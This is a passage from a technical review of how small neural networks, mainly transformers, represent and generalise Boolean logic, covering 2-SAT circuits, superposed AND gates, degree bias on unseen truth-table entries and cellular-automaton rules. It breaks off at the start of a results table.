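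The choice of activation function probably influenced the method the network learned. Networks with a sine function in the first layer learned much the same solution, but the author could not train a network that small using only tanh, a common S-shaped function. But periodic representations also occur in ordinary networks. Language models represent numbers as positions on a group of circles, according to *a geometric calculator*, published by the interpretability company Goodfire.

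The network scored perfectly on 32,385 combinations, which the author called all the possible inputs, but two 8-bit numbers form 65,536 ordered pairs, or 32,896 if order does not matter. Training also drew random pairs from the whole range, so the score does not measure performance on numbers held out of training.

The network can add shorter numbers if they are padded to 8 bits with leading zeros, but it has no inputs for a ninth bit. Giving it those inputs would not be enough, because the sum of two 9-bit numbers has 1,023 possible values instead of 511, and the existing waves do not cover the extra range. Two copies of the network side by side could not add 16-bit numbers either, because the network has no input or output for a carry.

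### Deciding whether a formula can be true

*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) studies a transformer that had to solve a harder problem called 2-SAT. A 2-SAT formula joins clauses with AND, and each clause joins two literals with OR, where a literal is a variable or its negation. The task is to decide whether the formula is satisfiable, meaning that some assignment of truth values makes it true. For example, (x₀ OR x₁) AND (x₁ OR NOT x₂) is satisfiable because it is true when x₀ is true and the other two variables are false. A formula with the four clauses (x₀ OR x₁), (x₀ OR NOT x₁), (NOT x₀ OR x₁) and (NOT x₀ OR NOT x₁) is unsatisfiable because each clause rules out a different one of the four possible assignments.

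Every formula in the experiment had ten clauses and at most five variables. Each clause was four tokens long: an opening bracket, two literals and a closing bracket. The literals were therefore always in the same positions, and the transformer gave its answer at the 41st token, a colon. It had two layers and a learned encoding for each position. After training on 1.2 million formulas, half of them satisfiable, it classified 99.76% of the test formulas correctly.

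The first layer works as a parser. At the second literal of each clause, attention gathers the clause's two literals, so that position holds the whole clause. Besides examining examples, Palumbo and colleagues calculated from the weights the least attention a clause's own literals could receive. They found that in every clause but the first, most of the attention must go to those literals, for any formula. In the first clause, the attention that doesn't go to the literals goes to an opening bracket that carries no information.

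The second layer tests assignments. Only 34 of the 512 hidden neurons in its feedforward block noticeably affect the answer, and all 34 push it towards "satisfiable". Each responds when the formula is true under one particular assignment, or under any of a few. Together they cover all 2⁵ = 32 assignments of the five variables, so the network computes the formula's truth table in parallel and checks whether it contains a true entry.

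A single neuron can test whether an assignment satisfies a formula of this kind, because the formula is true unless one of its clauses is false. If the neuron has a positive bias and each clause that is false under the assignment contributes a large negative amount, the neuron is active only when the formula contains no such clause. For the assignment that makes all five variables false, the false clauses are those with two unnegated literals, such as (x₀ OR x₁). Palumbo and colleagues show that the attention and feedforward parts of the layer can implement this scheme. The trained neurons follow it less neatly. For example, one is best described as active when the formula is true under one assignment and false under another.

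Trying every assignment works for five variables but scales badly. Ten variables have 1,024 assignments, twice as many as the layer has neurons, and twenty have more than a million. Known algorithms solve 2-SAT in polynomial time, so their running time grows far more slowly than the number of assignments. The training data did not require the network to learn one of these algorithms, since the layer easily had room for all 32 assignments of five variables.

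The parser does the same thing to every clause, which makes it look more reusable, but in this network its attention finds the first literal of a clause mainly through learned biases between particular positions, along with a general bias against brackets. An eleventh clause would occupy positions with no trained encoding, and a sixth variable would need a token that was absent from training.

### Four tests of an interpretation

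Palumbo and colleagues wrote the recovered algorithm as a short program with three steps: parse the clauses, evaluate the assignments and combine the results with OR. To compare it with the network, they defined translations in both directions. One turns the network's internal activity into symbols, such as a list of clauses, and the other turns symbols back into activity. They then required the program to satisfy four axioms, each of which allows a small rate of error:

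1. Prefix equivalence: running the program up to a given step predicts the network's state at that point.
2. Component equivalence: one step of the program predicts the network's next state from its actual previous state.
3. Prefix replaceability: the network's answer stays the same if the program replaces everything up to a given step.
4. Component replaceability: the answer stays the same if the program replaces one step only.

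The measured error rates, given as upper confidence bounds, were:

| Axiom | Parse | Evaluate | OR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefix equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 1.3% |
| Component equivalence | 0.004% | 18.2% | 0.4% |
| Prefix replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Component replaceability | 4.2% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 18.2% is high partly because a formula counts as an error if the program is wrong about any of the 34 neurons. These mistakes rarely change the answer, since another active neuron is usually enough to produce "satisfiable". Palumbo and colleagues also tried a simpler description, in which each neuron detects one or more assignments and nothing suppresses it. This description got the neurons' states wrong for 30.9% of formulas, but substituting it changed the answer for only 0.3%. Comparing outputs alone would have favoured the description that is less accurate about the neurons.

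The final OR gate is also an approximation. An OR gate needs only one true input, but in the network several moderately active neurons can together produce a "satisfiable" output. To make the substitution work, the researchers counted a neuron as true when its activity was above 0.5, but set true neurons to 2 when converting truth values back to activities. Without this increase, the substitution changed the answer for about a quarter of formulas.

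The two prefix axioms are meant to catch errors that build up from step to step. When Palumbo and colleagues replaced 1% of the parsed clauses with random ones, the results of the component tests for the later steps did not change, but the error in the final prefix test rose from 1.3% to 3.2%.

All four axioms measure errors over a chosen distribution of inputs, which here contains only ten-clause formulas. A program can therefore satisfy them without reliably predicting the network's behaviour on eleven clauses. The recovered program's parser is a loop that runs ten times, and a programmer could make it run eleven times by changing one number, but the network has no equivalent number to change.

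The researchers also applied the axioms to an earlier network that adds two numbers modulo 113, returning the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. According to the established interpretation, this network represents each number by sines and cosines whose frequencies are multiples of 2π/113, so another modulus would need other frequencies. The interpretation satisfied the axioms with very low error when the researchers treated states as equal if they had the same effect on later steps. When they rounded the values to one decimal place instead, the program's second step failed to match the network on every input.

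### The AND of every pair

Large networks are thought to handle many more features than they have neurons. The all-pairs AND problem, also called Universal-AND, is a small-scale test of whether many logic gates can share neurons too. A network receives m bits, of which only a few are 1 at a time, and has to compute xᵢ AND xⱼ for every pair. The obvious solution uses one hidden unit, ReLU(xᵢ + xⱼ − 1), for each pair, which takes 4,950 units for 100 inputs. The challenge is to use fewer hidden units when each output can only be a weighted sum of them.

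*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a solution that Hänni and colleagues constructed before anyone had looked at what training produces. Each neuron has a bias of −1 and connects to a random subset of the inputs. To read out x₁ AND x₂, one averages the neurons that connect to both. Each of these neurons outputs 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when only one is, unless another active input also connects to it, which is rare because the connections are sparse. For a sufficiently large number of inputs, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of that number. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but does not show that training would find them.

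In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained networks on the problem, usually with 100 inputs, three of them active, and 1,000 neurons. The networks learned a dense solution instead, in which every neuron responds to every input and contributes to every output. Each neuron's input weights take only two values, one positive and one negative, in no discernible pattern. The values are typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the inputs and −0.25 for the rest.

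For any pair of inputs, the neurons then fall into four groups. Group A has the positive weight on both inputs, B₁ only on the first, B₂ only on the second, and C on neither. With a bias of 0.05 and no other active inputs, their outputs for the four possible values of x₁, x₂ are:

| Group | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| B₁ | 0.05 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
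| B₂ | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4(A + C − B₁ − B₂) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The weighted sum in the last row computes AND, although no single group does. Other active inputs disturb each neuron by a different amount, but averaging over each group's many neurons removes most of this noise. Each pair of inputs divides the neurons into different groups, so all 4,950 gates can share the same neurons.

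Newgas estimates that the variance of the error is proportional to s²/d for the dense solution and s/(√d log² m) for the sparse construction, where s is the number of active inputs and d the number of neurons. The dense solution is therefore better when s is small compared with √d/log² m. Its individual neurons are noisier, but each answer averages over all of them. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many small weights.

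The estimate describes a trend in large networks and does not fully explain the results in these networks. The sparse construction connects a neuron to each input with probability log² m/√d. For m = 100 inputs and d = 1,000 neurons, this is about 0.67 with natural logarithms, so the construction would hardly be sparse at this size. Newgas also notes that his analysis relies on approximations he has not proved.

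### When the dense solution appears

The dense solution appeared over a wide range of network sizes. With fewer neurons it became noisier but kept its form. Even with enough neurons to give each of the 4,950 pairs its own exact AND gate, the network still learned shared, approximate gates.

The number of active inputs mattered more. When about ten or more of the 100 inputs were active, networks began to learn cruder solutions, especially if they had no more neurons than inputs. Some output roughly 0.4(xᵢ + xⱼ), a scaled sum equal to 0.4 when one input is active and 0.8 when both are. In others, training changed only the readout and left the first layer at its random starting values. With 50 active inputs and 100 neurons, group C disappeared.

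*Computational Superposition in a Toy Model of the U-AND Problem*, an earlier post by Newgas, reports further variations. When the number of active inputs varied during training, the weights settled less neatly on two values. When he froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout, the error was at most a constant factor larger. Mixing the inputs at random and applying ReLU therefore accounts for most of the network's performance, and training the first layer only refines the result. A commenter pointed out that Hänni and colleagues had already described a different dense construction with random weights.

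The training objective may also matter. *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) studies the related problem of computing more ReLU functions than a network has neurons. Instead of the usual squared error, training minimised the fourth power of the error, which penalises large errors more heavily. The resulting network encoded each input using only a few neurons. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) recounts that other researchers had attributed the success of networks trained with squared error on this problem largely to a term that mixes the inputs, rather than to real sharing of neurons. This criticism does not automatically apply to Newgas's result, which concerns a different problem, but it does mean that "training prefers dense circuits" is too broad a conclusion.

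The all-pairs network has no general AND gate that could accept any two inputs, because each pair has its own readout weights. Extending it to a 101st input might still be fairly easy. The experiment with frozen weights suggests that the new input could connect randomly to the existing neurons, and that only the readouts for its 100 new pairs would need training.

Using the outputs as inputs to further gates is harder, because they are only approximately 0 or 1 and the errors accumulate. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes how Hänni and colleagues handle this in their designs for deeper circuits by alternating computing layers with error-correcting layers. This problem did not arise in Newgas's networks because they had a single hidden layer.

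### Why XOR becomes readable too

Weighted sums of the four groups of neurons can produce any truth table for the two inputs, not only AND, because the groups' rows in the table are linearly independent (none is a weighted sum of the others). XOR, for example, is (20/3)(B₁ + B₂ − 2C), which gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four input pairs in the order of the table. A probe could therefore read XOR from a network that was trained only on AND and never uses XOR.

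Newgas offers this as an explanation for Sam Marks's 2024 finding that linear probes could often read the XOR of two features in language models, even when the combination seemed to have no use. In Newgas's account, the two features need not be logically related. If a network computes ANDs within two separate sets of inputs, it may reduce noise by using all its neurons for both, which also makes combinations across the two sets readable.

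Marks worried that this could lead probes to learn the wrong feature. Suppose a researcher trains a probe to detect x₁ using only examples in which x₂ is 0. On those examples, x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ are identical, so the probe might learn either one. When x₂ is 1, the two are opposites, so a probe that learned XOR would always be wrong.

Newgas expects most probes to avoid this. With the values in the table, the largest group weight needed to read x₁ is 4, while XOR needs one of about 13. Since training usually penalises large weights, it should favour x₁. He acknowledges that some combinations of weights and penalty reverse this preference. He derived his prediction from the toy network and did not test it on probes of language models.

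### Reading formulas from the signs of weights

If many gates share the same neurons, looking at one neuron at a time reveals little. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) propose combinatorial interpretability, a method that examines the pattern of positive and negative weights across all the neurons and ignores their exact sizes. Inputs that belong to the same logical feature, such as x₁ AND x₂, have matching signs on a particular set of neurons, a pattern the researchers call a feature channel. Different channels may overlap, which is why a single neuron seems to respond to unrelated things.

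For example, a network of four neurons, built by hand, can compute an OR of six clauses, each the AND of two inputs, if at most two of the twelve inputs are active. Each clause has its own pair of neurons as its channel, and four neurons form exactly six pairs. Both inputs of a clause connect to its two neurons with weight 1, and every neuron has a bias of −1.

If both inputs of one clause are active, each neuron in its channel outputs 1, for a total of 2. Two active inputs from different clauses have at most one neuron in common, so the total is at most 1. A threshold of 1.5 therefore gives the right answer. One could recover all six clauses from the positions of the positive weights alone by finding which inputs have the same pattern.

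The example also shows how channels interfere. Suppose three inputs are active, one each from the clauses with channels {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3}. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 then each receive two active inputs and output 1. The total is 3, so the network outputs "true" although no clause is satisfied.

Adler and colleagues found such codes in networks trained by gradient descent, and tested this interpretation by recovering the formulas from the weights. Such a code could also compute formulas of the opposite form, in which AND joins OR clauses, if the network detected violated clauses. By De Morgan's laws, (x₁ OR x₂) AND (x₃ OR x₄) is equivalent to NOT((NOT x₁ AND NOT x₂) OR (NOT x₃ AND NOT x₄)), and the part inside the outer brackets is again a set of ANDs joined by OR. Similarly, a false clause silences the neurons in the 2-SAT transformer.

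This method can identify the formula a network has learned without running the network on any inputs, unlike most of the techniques in the previous section. But each feature channel is specific to particular inputs. The code for x₁ AND x₂ is a set of weights attached to x₁ and x₂, so the network can't use it for a new pair, x₁₃ and x₁₄. It has to learn a separate code for that pair through training.

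## Can a network infer cases of a rule that it was never shown?

When one entry of a truth table is missing from the training data, two operations fit the remaining examples. The network's output for that entry depends partly on which functions gradient descent tends to find, and partly on whether the rest of the data contain indirect evidence about the entry.

### The lowest-degree fit

The tendency of gradient descent is easiest to describe if we write the bit 0 as +1 and the bit 1 as −1. The parity of three bits is then their product, x₀x₁x₂, because each −1 reverses the sign. Every function of such bits equals exactly one polynomial made of products of different bits (there are no squares, since a bit times itself is 1). The polynomial's degree is the number of bits in its longest product, so three-bit parity has degree 3.

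When training omits one entry of a truth table, a simpler polynomial may fit the remaining entries. With bits written as ±1, two-bit XOR is x₀x₁, but the degree-1 polynomial x₀ + x₁ − 1 matches it on every input except (−1, −1), where it gives −3 instead of the correct +1.

The same thing happens with three bits. Let y(x) be the parity of input x, let p be the missing input, and suppose a polynomial g of degree 2 or less equals y on the other seven. Now add up g(x)y(x) over all eight inputs. Each term of g leaves out at least one bit, and flipping that bit reverses y without changing the term. The contributions therefore cancel in pairs, and the total is 0. Each of the seven known inputs contributes 1, because g and y are equal there. The missing input must then contribute −7, which means that

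g(p) = −7y(p)

The lowest-degree fit has the wrong sign at the missing entry p, whichever entry that is. If p is (−1, −1, −1), for example, the fit is x₀x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₂x₀ − x₀ − x₁ − x₂ + 1, which equals 7 at p, where parity is −1. By the same argument, the fit for n bits equals −(2ⁿ − 1)y(p) at p, where y(p) is the parity of p.

### What trained networks output

*Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, a 2022 paper, hypothesized that networks are biased towards low-degree polynomials. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) proposed a more precise version of the hypothesis, in which networks learn the polynomial that fits the training data with the least weight on the highest-degree terms, then the least on the next-highest, and so on. They proved that certain simple networks approach this polynomial. One is the random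 features model, a network whose hidden layer stays at its random starting values while training adjusts only the output weights.

The proof for the random features model also explains the tendency. With suitable activation functions, a product of k bits has an average squared strength in the hidden units that shrinks like 1/dᵏ, where d is the number of input bits. Longer products are therefore weaker and need larger output weights. Gradient descent starting from zero output weights reaches the smallest weights that fit the data, so it uses shorter products when the data allow it.

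The evidence for transformers is experimental. Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on 15-bit inputs, and on the XOR task they learned a function very close to x₀ + x₁ − 1. In a harder task, the transformers had to compute the sum of 15 three-bit parities, one for each run of three neighbouring bits on a ring. The training data omitted every input whose first three bits were all −1. The lowest-degree polynomial that fits the training data is off by 8 on the omitted inputs, which make up an eighth of all inputs, so its mean squared error over all inputs is 8. The transformers' average error was 8.14.

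Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026) repeated these tasks in *Making Transformers Logical*, with five random starts for each. On two-bit parity, a standard transformer scored 100% on the inputs it had seen and 0% on the missing combination. On the ring task, it scored about 94% and 4%. When they added an attention mask that steered each transformer towards the combinations of bits that mattered, accuracy on the missing inputs rose to 100% on parity and 99% on the ring task. But they used their knowledge of the rule to design the mask, which they describe as "in effect an oracle assumption".

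The lowest-degree fit is sometimes right. Ma and colleagues also tested the majority of three bits, leaving out every input whose first two bits are both −1. On those inputs, the lowest-degree fit has the right sign if the third bit is −1 and the wrong sign if it is +1. The standard transformer's accuracy on the missing inputs averaged 60% and varied widely between runs. Parity is unusually hard because changing any bit reverses the answer.

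### When the tendency weakens

Abbe and colleagues found several exceptions. One task was four-bit parity with the first bit fixed at +1 during training. A transformer almost recovered the full rule when the input contained only those four bits, but it learned the lower-degree solution when a few irrelevant bits were added. Ordinary feedforward networks often learned a mixture of the two, and large learning rates could increase the share of the higher-degree term.

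In Abbe and colleagues' main experiments, every position could attend to every other. When they allowed positions to attend only backwards and removed the positional encoding, the result depended on where the relevant bits were. When the target was the XOR of the first two of 16 bits, with the first fixed at +1, the average learned function was 0.45x₁ + 0.55x₀x₁, about halfway between the simpler solution, x₁, and the intended one, x₀x₁. For most other placements, the transformer still learned something close to the lowest-degree fit.

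Another way to recover the missing term is to penalise the network when reordering the input bits changes its output. On the ring task, this cut the mean error from 8.14 to 0.95. The penalty is only approximately right for this task, because rotating the ring leaves the sum unchanged but some other reorderings change it. It still pushed the transformer to treat the first three bits like the other triples.

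Lintilhac and Shaikh (2026), in *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers*, point out that the case for a lowest-degree tendency in transformers rests on experiments and on proofs for much simpler networks. They derive a bound on a transformer's test error that grows with the cube of the rule's degree. The bound holds if training finds a solution at least as good, in certain respects, as one they constructed. It applies to test inputs from the training distribution, so it supports a preference for low degree but doesn't predict the output for a missing entry.

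A function's sensitivity is the number of single-bit changes to an input that alter its output. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that randomly initialised transformers tend to compute low-sensitivity functions on long inputs, and reports that this tendency persists after training. Parity has the highest possible sensitivity. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) extends the question about degree to functions whose inputs are not bits.

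### Rule 150 and its hidden entry

In all these tasks, the training data contain no evidence about the missing outputs. An experiment from 2026 removed one entry of an XOR rule from direct training but left indirect evidence of it in the data. The rule belonged to a cellular automaton, a row of cells that all change together in steps. Each cell is 0 or 1, and its next value depends on its current value and those of its two neighbours. In Rule 150, the next value is the XOR of all three:

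| Left, centre, right | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next value of the centre | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The rule's name comes from its outputs, since 10010110 is 150 in binary.

Suppose the hidden entry is 111, for which the right answer is 1. The three entries that differ from it in one bit (110, 101 and 011) all give 0. The three that differ in two bits give 1, and 000, which differs in all three, gives 0. A majority vote among the nearest one, three, five or seven entries therefore always gives 0. Giving nearer entries more weight does not help, because the three nearest all give 0 and count at least as much as the three that give 1. The same argument works for every other entry, since changing any one bit reverses the parity.

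Proofs extend this result to several standard methods, including decision trees and Gaussian-kernel regression, which predicts from a smooth measure of similarity between inputs. *The Eigenlearning Framework* (2021) had already shown that parity is hard to learn with a broad class of kernel methods, including those that describe very wide fully connected networks.

These proofs assume that similarity means having the same bits in the same places. A trained network could represent 111 and 100 as similar because both have odd parity, and a similarity vote on that representation would succeed. The proofs therefore rule out predictions based on the similarity of raw inputs, but not those based on the similarity of learned features.

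### How a later step reveals the answer

A wrong output for 111 can cause errors one step later, in cells whose correct values are in the training data. In the following example, all cells outside the displayed section are 0.

| | Correct values | If 111 wrongly gives 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 | 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 |
| After one step | 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 **0** 0 1 0 |
| After two steps | 1 1 0 1 0 1 1 | 1 1 **1 0 1** 1 1 |

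After one step, only the middle cell is wrong, and training does not penalise that error because the cell's output is hidden. After two steps, three cells are wrong. Their correct neighbourhoods were 101, 010 and 101, none of which is the hidden entry, 111, so training does penalise these errors. Changing the output for 111 can correct them.

A calculation confirmed that two steps contain enough information to determine the hidden outputs. On average, about 12.5 of the 101 cells in each row had hidden outputs after the first step. One step gave no equations for these outputs, while two steps gave an average of 31.4, which determined every hidden output in every sample.

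This evidence can affect training only if the network uses its own predictions. In multi-step training, the network predicts the next row, then uses that prediction as input to predict the row after it. In the "soft" version, it passes on probabilities, such as 0.3 for a cell that is probably 0. Gradient descent can then trace an error in the second row back to a slightly wrong probability in the first. In the "hard" version, the network rounds each prediction to 0 or 1 before the next step.

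In *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers* (2024), a transformer predicted an automaton's next state with an average accuracy of 0.96. The average fell to 0.80 when the model had to predict two steps ahead in one pass, and below 0.75 for three or four steps.

### Which runs recovered the hidden entries

The experiment tested two-layer transformers on several rules. Rule 30 is left XOR (centre OR right), and Rule 106 is (left AND centre) XOR right. Rules D and G depend on five cells, so their tables have 32 entries. A run counted as a success if the network was right for at least 70% of the cells with hidden outputs.

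| Rule | Hidden entries | Training | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | each of 8 in turn | soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 80 |
| 150 | each of 6 that had always failed | soft, 220 epochs | 47 of 60 |
| 30 | each of 8 in turn | soft, 50 epochs | 41 of 80 |
| 30 | each of 8 in turn | hard, 50 epochs | 16 of 80 |
| 106 | each of 8 in turn | soft, 50 epochs | 55 of 80 |
| D | 8 of 32 together | soft, 50 epochs | 10 of 10 |
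| D | 8 of 32 together | no multi-step training | 0 of 10 |
| D | 16 of 32 together | soft, 50 epochs | 0 of 10 |
| G | 28 of 32 together | soft, 50 epochs | 8 of 10 |

For Rule D, average accuracy on the hidden entries was 63.1% without multi-step training, 65.5% with hard predictions and 96.7% with soft ones. Including later steps helped little for this rule unless training could adjust the intermediate probabilities. Soft predictions are not strictly necessary, however. For Rule 30, 10 of 60 runs with hard predictions succeeded on the six entries for which a vote among the three nearest entries gives the wrong answer, and some of these runs reached 100%.

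The longer runs for Rule 150 covered only the six entries that no run had recovered after 50 epochs. All ten runs succeeded for each of 001, 011, 100 and 110, but only 4 of 10 recovered 111, the entry in the example above, and 3 of 10 recovered 000. Runs on Rule 150 usually recovered an entry completely or not at all, so an average accuracy would describe few individual networks.

Accuracy on hidden entries usually stayed low until the network was right about roughly 85% of the outputs it was directly trained on, and then rose quickly. This fits the explanation based on later errors, because an error in the second step could have many causes while the network still makes many mistakes on visible entries. Hiding more entries removes evidence, but rules differ greatly in how many entries can be hidden before networks fail to infer them. Ten runs on Rule D succeeded with 14 entries hidden and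 none succeeded with 16, while most runs on Rule G succeeded with only four entries visible.

Two steps of data don't guarantee success. The calculation that two steps determine the hidden outputs assumes that the network already applies Rule 150 correctly everywhere else. But a transformer reads the whole row and can learn a different rule. In failed runs on two of the entries, the networks learned alternatives that seemed consistent with their training.

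Two other learning methods, random forests and nearest-neighbour predictors, did poorly with the same data. They received the starting row, a position and a step number, and trained on the visible cells of the first four steps. On two hidden entries, random forests were right at most 11.8% of the time and nearest-neighbour predictors at most 42.5%. But these methods predicted each step directly from the starting row, so they could not use an error at the second step to correct an output at the first.

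The experiment shows that a transformer can infer an output it has never seen from the consequences of that output, even when the most similar examples all suggest the wrong answer. The comparison does not show that the transformer extrapolated from seven entries to the eighth, because training a simple table of eight adjustable probabilities through two soft steps would also adjust the hidden entry toward its correct value.

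### Inside two successful networks

One transformer block can implement any three-cell rule as a lookup table. Two attention heads fetch the left and right neighbours, and eight ReLU units each detect one neighbourhood and push the output toward 0 or 1. For Rule 150, the four detectors for neighbourhoods with odd parity are enough. These detectors, like the string detectors for ten-bit parity described earlier, include no reusable XOR gate.

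The circuit analysis covered two separately trained Rule 150 networks that were 100% accurate on their hidden entry. A polynomial fitted to their outputs had the structure of XOR. This confirms that the networks compute the right function of the three cells, but a lookup table with the same outputs would give the same polynomial.

Tests of individual layers were more informative. Removing the first layer cut accuracy on the hidden entry to 20.5% in one network and 13.1% in the other, and removing the second cut it to 0% in both. Linear probes recovered the XOR of the three cells with only 56.8% accuracy after the first layer, but 98.4% after the second. The activity of some units in the second layer's feedforward block also closely matched the XOR. In one network, a unit's activity averaged 1.00 when the XOR was 1 and 0.00 when it was 0.

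These results suggest that the second layer completes the XOR computation, but they do not establish that the parity unit causes the answer, because probes and average activities only show correlations. The patching results add little evidence about where the computation happens. Flipping the neighbouring cells reduced accuracy to about 6%, and restoring the original activity recovered at least 98.6% of the accuracy at every point tested, including the input embedding. Restoring the embedding amounts to restoring the input itself, so it would repair the answer wherever the computation took place. The analysis covered only two fully successful networks, so it cannot explain why other runs failed or show whether all successful runs use the same method.

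### Operator pairs missing from training

A second experiment in the same study left out a combination of operators instead of a truth-table entry. It used whole numbers from 0 to 63, written as six bits, and seven operators: XOR, OR, AND, NOR, NAND, and left and right shifts by one bit. The transformer received five numbers a, b, c, d and u. The first four satisfied (a op₁ b) op₂ c = d for two unknown operators. The transformer had to identify both operators, calculate e = a op₁ b, and then calculate e op₂ u.

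For example, the inputs might be 12, 9, 6, 7 and 8. The first four fit the operators XOR and then OR, because 12 XOR 9 = 5 and 5 OR 6 = 7. The network should therefore output these two operators, the intermediate result 5, and the final result 5 OR 8 = 13.

Seven operators make 49 ordered pairs. For each test, the network trained on 48 pairs, with one left out. Every operator still appeared equally often in each position during training, so the missing pair contained no unfamiliar operator. The network was an encoder–decoder transformer, which reads the inputs with one set of layers and writes its answer token by token with another. It had about 180,000 weights and trained on around 144,000 examples.

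The transformers averaged 41.8% accuracy on the missing pair over all 49 tests, with a range of 9.2% to 73.2%, even though they had seen both operators many times in training. On pairs from training, they scored 88–94%. Kernel regression averaged 4.3% on the missing pair, and nearest-neighbour prediction and a simple feedforward network both scored 0% in every test.

A program estimated a truth table for each operator from the training examples, then tried every pair of operators. It scored at least 99.2% on the seven missing pairs with reported results, so the data contained almost everything needed to solve them. Some pairs were harder for the transformer because their operators were easy to confuse or lost information. For instance, a right shift discards the last bit, so two different numbers can give the same result. The transformer scored only 28.2% on a right shift followed by XOR.

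The transformer was more accurate when it wrote out the intermediate results. For XOR followed by OR, its accuracy fell from 73.2% to 29.1% when it had to name the operators without doing the calculation. Replacing the operators' names with arbitrary letters barely changed accuracy for this pair (73.0%), so the transformer did not depend on the familiar symbols, although it had learned the letters' meanings in training.

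Two interventions gave evidence about the network's method. Replacing a or b with a random number changed the predicted first operator in 62–74% of cases, while replacing u changed it in at most 3%. In one network, removing one attention head reduced accuracy on the missing pair from 69% to 47%, but lowered accuracy on the training pairs by only 1.7 percentage points. A test on the training pairs alone would have missed how much that head mattered for the missing pair.

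### Rules inferred from a table or sequence

A transformer can also receive examples of a new rule as input, without any change to its weights. *What exactly has TabPFN learned to do?* (2025) tests TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Given a parity truth table with one row missing, TabPFN could approximately predict that row's parity when the researchers combined several of its predictions. Its accuracy improved as the number of bits rose from three to ten. With only 127 of the 1,024 rows for ten bits, it was more than 99% accurate. Earlier training on other tables can therefore help a transformer predict a missing row better than it would by copying the most similar rows.

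Whether a network can infer unseen cases of a rule depends on how they relate to the cases it has seen. Kazemian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Induction Heads*, trained two-layer transformers on cellular automata with a different rule for each sequence. The transformers predicted later rows almost perfectly on deterministic rules absent from training. The first layer gathered a cell's neighbourhood, and the second found earlier occurrences of the same neighbourhood and used what had followed them. Each rule's output for each neighbourhood was drawn independently, so the outputs already seen provided no information about the output for a neighbourhood that had not yet occurred. For such a neighbourhood, if cells had two possible values, even the best possible predictor could only give each value a probability of one half.

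## Do learned operators work in new combinations and on new symbols?

A network's training data may contain NOT before variables and before AND, and OR in many other places, but never NOT directly before OR. A network that has learned NOT as a general operation should handle the new combination. Langedijk, Jumelet and Zuidema (2025) tested this by training networks on logical formulas with one combination left out, in *Propositional Logic for Probing Generalization in Neural Networks*.

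### Finding an assignment that makes a formula true

In their task, a network receives a formula and has to output truth values for its variables that make the formula true. The formulas contain up to five variables, a to e, and five operators: NOT, AND, OR, XOR and IFF ("if and only if", which is true when both sides have the same truth value). They use prefix notation, which puts each operator before its arguments and so needs no brackets. For example, (NOT a) AND (b OR c) becomes

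AND NOT a OR b c

AND takes two arguments, which here are "NOT a" and "OR b c". One correct answer is a = 0, b = 1, which leaves out c because the formula is then true whatever c is. Another is a = 0, c = 1. The training data give only one answer per formula, but in testing the researchers accepted any assignment that guarantees the formula is true.

The formulas came from an earlier dataset by Christopher Hahn and colleagues. In that dataset, an operator's second argument was about twice as long as its first on average (5.5 tokens against 2.7), and a model could use this difference as a shortcut. A transformer trained on this data scored 94.5% on similar formulas but only 56.6% on formulas with the arguments swapped. Swapping does not change a formula's meaning, because AND, OR, XOR and IFF are all symmetric. Langedijk and colleagues therefore swapped the arguments at random in half of the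 cases, and a transformer trained on the rebalanced data scored about 94.5% on both kinds of formula.

They compared four networks, which all wrote their answers with the same kind of transformer decoder but read the formulas differently:

- A plain transformer, whose positional encoding gives each token's place in the row.
- A tree transformer, whose positional encoding gives each token's place in the formula's tree of operators and arguments.
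- A graph convolutional network, which passes information only between an operator and its arguments.
- An LSTM, an older design that reads one token at a time and updates a memory.

After training on 800,000 formulas with nothing left out, they solved 94%, 91%, 87% and 90% of new formulas respectively.

### Removing a combination but keeping its meaning

The researchers then made seven training sets, each without one combination. Deleting every formula that contains NOT before OR would also have removed many examples in which both arguments must be false, so they used De Morgan's laws to replace each negated OR with an AND of negations. For the training set without NOT before AND, they replaced each negated AND with an OR of negations.

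In the training set without NOT before OR, the formula NOT (a OR (b AND c)), or "NOT OR a AND b c" in prefix notation, becomes (NOT a) AND NOT (b AND c), or "AND NOT a NOT AND b c". The answer a = 0, b = 0 stays the same because it is correct for both versions. The network still trains on an example with this meaning and this output, but its training inputs never contain NOT immediately followed by OR.

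A negated XOR can also be rewritten, since NOT (A XOR B) is equivalent to A IFF B. So can an AND whose first argument is negated, for instance by swapping its arguments. The researchers deleted formulas containing any of the other three combinations. This removed about half of the data for a negated b and for an IFF with a negated argument, and about a quarter for an XOR inside an AND.

A network can often solve a long random formula without processing the combination omitted from training. In a formula such as A OR B, satisfying either side is enough. Langedijk and colleagues also built 8,301 short test formulas from templates that make the combination harder to avoid. In (NOT (a XOR c)) OR (NOT e AND e), the second half can never be true, so the network has to solve the first. Networks trained on all combinations scored at least 97.5% on this test, while random guessing scores about 26%.

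The table shows how often each network solved formulas containing the combination that its training set lacked.

| Omitted combination | Plain transformer | Tree transformer | Graph network | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
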